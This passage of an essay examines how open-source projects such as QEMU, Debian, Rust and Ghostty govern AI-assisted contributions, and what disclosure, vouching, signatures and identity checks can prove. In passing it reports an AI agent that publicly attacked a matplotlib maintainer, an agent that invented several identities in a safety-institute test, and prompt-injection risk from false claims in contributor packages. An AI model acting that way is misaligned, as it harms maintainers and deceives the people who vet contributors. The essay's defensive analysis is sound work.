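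QEMU banned AI-generated contributions because its maintainers did not see how anyone could truthfully sign the Developer Certificate of Origin for a model's output. On 29 May 2026, Bonzini proposed relaxing the ban because projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble and better tools had made a total ban harder to justify (Bonzini 2026, *docs/devel*). The proposal would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, which QEMU could easily remove if they turned out to copy somebody's code. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

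Peter Maydell, replying to Bonzini, objected to that exception. A maintainer can reasonably volunteer for extra review work, he argued, but the copyright risk falls on the whole project, so one maintainer's consent shouldn't be enough. He was also doubtful about AI-written documentation. Documentation should record what the developers intended, and only people can check it, whereas code at least has to compile and pass tests. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI is very helpful to non-native English speakers. It is unclear whether QEMU has adopted the proposal.

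The 20-line limit makes sense for copyright and for reviewers' time, but it wouldn't keep out hostile code. The Minnesota researchers' patches were each under five lines long.

A ban can reduce careless patches if people obey it, and it saves maintainers from arguing about each one. It does not stop anyone willing to lie. The Debian developers who proposed a ban conceded that enforcing it could be difficult, and called it a statement of intent that they trusted the community to follow in good faith.

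### Conditions for using AI

Hora and colleagues found that 67.3 per cent of the policies they studied required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code. Nearly half required disclosure, but projects disagree about its form. Some ask for a line naming the AI tool, while others forbid the credit line that certain agents add automatically.

Rust accepts LLM-generated changes only when they are disclosed and "Pre-arranged, noncritical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed", as Treude and Baltes quote its policy. Reviewers may close anything that doesn't comply "no questions asked". The requirements that changes be pre-arranged and noncritical are probably the most useful, because reviewers can turn down a proposal before there is any code to read, and a flaw that gets past review should do less harm in noncritical code. Rust had 1,281 open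 pull requests, which helps explain why the policy lets reviewers avoid long arguments over each refusal.

LLVM requires human approval before an agent acts in the project's online spaces. That gives its maintainers a reason to block an account like MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post, without discussing its code. LLVM also asks for an Assisted-by line.

Fedora's council requires contributors to disclose AI use "when the significant part of the contribution is taken from a tool without changes", according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025). Read literally, this lets a contributor avoid disclosure by editing the output a little.

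Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about generative AI in August 2026. Voters ranked the options, and an option won if it beat each of the others in a two-way comparison. They chose "Responsible Use of Generative AI", according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Under that proposal, contributors are expected to understand, review and test what AI produces, and encouraged to disclose its use. They should discuss bulk or automated changes beforehand, and a person must oversee and answer for any automated process. The closest rival, which lost by 148 votes to 203, was a proposal that contributors should disclose significant AI use.

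The proposal to write a ban into Debian's Social Contract, its founding statement of principles, needed three votes in favour for each vote against, but got 144 in favour and 257 against. A milder proposal, to keep AI output out of direct contributions but let people use AI for research and analysis, beat "none of the above" by 213 votes to 192, so a narrow majority would apparently have accepted it over no decision. The winning proposal beat the milder one by 251 to 139.

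Earlier in 2026, the developers of GTK, the toolkit that GNOME programs use for their windows and buttons, agreed to a policy that Bassi wrote to keep out basic slop. On 19 November he proposed a stricter default for GNOME, which would have barred contributors from using LLMs in public but allowed private use. Any GNOME project could replace the default with its own policy, so it would have applied mainly to projects that hadn't chosen one. It was still a proposal when Bassi took a break from GNOME on 27 November.

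These conditions target honest mistakes and people who submit work they haven't read. An attacker would say they had reviewed the code, and might have done so.

### Limits on who may submit

Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. According to the change that introduced its policy, agentic programming removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit low-effort contributions. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project also requires people to disclose AI use and understand their code, and penalises low-effort AI work.

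Vouching lets a maintainer judge a person once instead of reading every patch that arrives. This should work well against thousands of strangers using agents. It is weaker against a patient attacker, who only needs one maintainer to make one mistake. If maintainers vouch for 200 people and have a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each of them, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Maintainers should therefore still read patches from people they have vouched for.

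Ladybird takes code changes only from its maintainers. OpenAI also refuses outside code in the repository for its Codex agent, because writing the code "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". Such a rule saves the most review time and prevents unknown accounts from collecting merged patches in that project. But it suits a company with paid developers much better than a volunteer library whose only maintainer wants to retire.

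GitHub offers some of these limits as settings. Maintainers can turn off pull requests, accept them only from collaborators, or cap the number open from people without write access, with exemptions for those they trust. Treude and Baltes found that restricting who may contribute was the most often adopted response in the 50 documents they reviewed. They didn't choose the documents to represent software projects in general, so the finding doesn't show how common such restrictions are.

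A cap works best against accounts that send many pull requests to one project, but most of the slop that maintainers identify doesn't seem to arrive that way. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* searched 10,000 repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label, and found 1,786 in 76 repositories, from 1,074 people. The typical author had opened just one. A limit of two open pull requests per person, like curl's, would have stopped few of these pull requests. It also wouldn't stop an account like Kai Gritun, which spread its requests over many projects.

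### What signatures and build records prove

A developer can sign a commit with a private key, a secret that only they should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody altered the commit after it was signed. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key approved exactly this change, but not who wrote it or whether anybody understood it.

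A cryptographic signature doesn't always show that a person approved a contribution, because an agent running on a developer's computer may be able to use the developer's signing key. One of the losing proposals in Debian's vote would have required contributors to add their own signatures and Signed-off-by lines. That would be a reasonable check on agents, but someone who signs whatever their agent produces would still pass it.

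Build provenance covers a later step, when a project turns its source code into the files that people download. An automated build service makes the files and signs a record that includes the source version it used and a fingerprint of the result. Users can check that the fingerprint matches the file they downloaded. With reproducible builds, other people can also build the same source and see whether they get an identical result.

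These checks would have made the xz attack harder, since part of the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository. If distributions had accepted only archives built automatically from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put that part there, where somebody might have noticed it. But Jia Tan could also change the repository, and build provenance would then have correctly shown that the backdoored release came from xz's own source.

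Signatures and build records help protect AI-written code against someone who steals an account or swaps a file after review, but they can't help a maintainer decide whether to accept a patch. If an honest developer signs a patch containing an LLM's subtle mistake and a trustworthy service builds it, every signature and build check will pass.

### Checking who a contributor is

Some projects go further and try to tie a key to a real person. Debian has long asked prospective developers to have existing developers sign their key, normally after checking an identity document. This makes it harder for one attacker or agent to appear as several trusted people. The agent that invented several identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test would have struggled to show an identity document in person.

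Identity checks usually apply to people who want authority over a project, but the accounts that pushed Lasse Collin to hand over part of xz only posted complaints on a mailing list. A project that demanded identification from everyone who complained would lose many useful bug reports, and some honest contributors have good reasons to keep their names private.

A verified person may also let an agent do all the work, use somebody else's account or intend harm from the start. An identity check still gives the project someone to hold responsible. This accountability may deter a careless employee more than a foreign intelligence service, which can put forward a real person who has real documents.

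### Rebuilding a change instead of merging it

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose that outsiders should supply what they have learned and let the project produce the code. Their process has seven stages:

1. The contributor explores the problem with a coding agent, then writes and tests a change.
2. An agent condenses the code, tests and record of the work into a package that explains what is needed and gives the evidence.
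3. An agent puts the package into the form that reviewers prefer, such as a design memo or a test plan.
4. The contributor corrects the package and takes responsibility for it.
5. The project's reviewers decide whether they want the change.
6. The project's own agent writes the code, following the project's rules and tests.
7. Reviewers examine that code in the usual way.

A flaw planted in the contributor's code would not go straight into the project. In the strictest version, the project's agent never sees that code. The package might still contain a false claim, such as that a safety check is unnecessary, and Liu and Gao's experiments suggest that models can accept such claims. Passing on only structured claims approved by reviewers, as Zhang and Sun recommend, reduces the opportunity for prompt injection but doesn't rule it out. The project's own agent can also make mistakes, and a weakness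 in its model could affect every change from outside the project.

The process may not save reviewers any time, because they have to judge the package first and the code later. Zhang and Sun admit this is probably too much for small fixes. It reduces reviewers' work overall only if they would otherwise spend more effort figuring out what an outsider's code is for. Contributors also do more work and may not be named as authors of the final code, so Zhang and Sun suggest crediting them separately for the knowledge they supplied.

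Zhang and Sun have so far run only a small pilot, in which they made packages from seven pull requests that projects had already merged. They judged that six of the packages held enough information to rebuild the change. The exception was an automatic update to a list, because a summary didn't include every entry. They also added harmless stand-ins for malicious code, and all seven packages rejected them. But the test program had labelled those additions as illegitimate, so the result doesn't show that the process could recognise an attack. No maintainers took part, and Zhang and Sun present the pilot as a check on their method and don't claim that it reduces review work.

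Treude and Baltes found two similar proposals, in which outsiders would contribute prompts. Neither reported a project using the idea.

### Whether policies change disclosure or review

There is little evidence on what these rules achieve. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, cites a 2026 study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich in which adopting an AI policy was associated with more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. It reports that the study also found differences in code quality.

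An association doesn't show that the policies caused these changes. Projects may write a policy because they are receiving more AI-assisted work, which would itself produce more disclosures. If a project gets 100 AI-assisted pull requests before its policy and 200 afterwards, and contributors disclose AI use in 14 per cent of them each time, disclosures double from 14 to 28 although contributors are no more likely to disclose. Projects that write policies may also have more active maintainers, who would discuss patches at greater length even without a policy.

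A better study would compare projects that adopted a policy with similar projects that didn't, before and after the adoption. Treude and Baltes plan such a comparison for projects that restrict or switch off pull requests. Projects that match in every important respect would still be hard to find. A project usually restricts pull requests because something has gone wrong, and the number of pull requests might have fallen again even without the restriction. GitHub could get clearer results by offering a new setting to randomly chosen projects first.

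Measuring disclosure also requires some way of finding the people who don't disclose. In the study of maintainer-identified slop, authors disclosed AI use in 14 per cent of the flagged requests, including 1 per cent where they did so only after a maintainer asked. The remaining 86 per cent doesn't measure how many AI users hide it, because the sample contains only requests that maintainers disliked and not every project required disclosure. Some authors also may not have used AI, since one of the reasons maintainers gave was that the work looked like AI to them.

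### The cost to newcomers and the trusted insider

Afroz and colleagues attribute an 18 per cent drop in merge rates for one-time contributors to AI-generated contributions. They compared merge rates in 294 repositories from 2025 onwards with a forecast based on earlier years. The drop is relative, so if the forecast rate had been 50 per cent, the actual rate would have been about 41 per cent. This method can't fully separate the effect of worse patches from that of stricter maintainers, because the rate would also fall if maintainers started closing strangers' pull requests unread.

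The same study quotes people who mentor beginners in open source. One organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years, and another had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers. One mentor said they used to be able to tell from a patch what had confused its author, but that LLMs now hide those gaps in understanding. Maintainers closed or flagged most of the slop requests without giving a reason, which saves time but means that honest newcomers don't learn why they were turned away.

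Restrictions may help a project now but leave it short of maintainers later. Afroz and colleagues call this a sustainability trap, because projects tend to choose the defences that take the least effort. Treude and Baltes note that project owners used to decide whom to trust with commit rights partly by watching outsiders' public work. A project that takes no outside code has to find new maintainers another way, perhaps through a friend's recommendation or an employer.

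That could make the project easier for a patient insider to exploit. Jia Tan would probably have passed a vouching test, because Collin knew their work. An identity check might have exposed a false name, but not a real person with bad intentions. Once Jia Tan was trusted, a rule against outside code would have kept out strangers who might have reviewed the project closely, while Jia Tan went on making releases. Requiring a second person to approve each release would be more useful, but at xz that person could only have been Collin.
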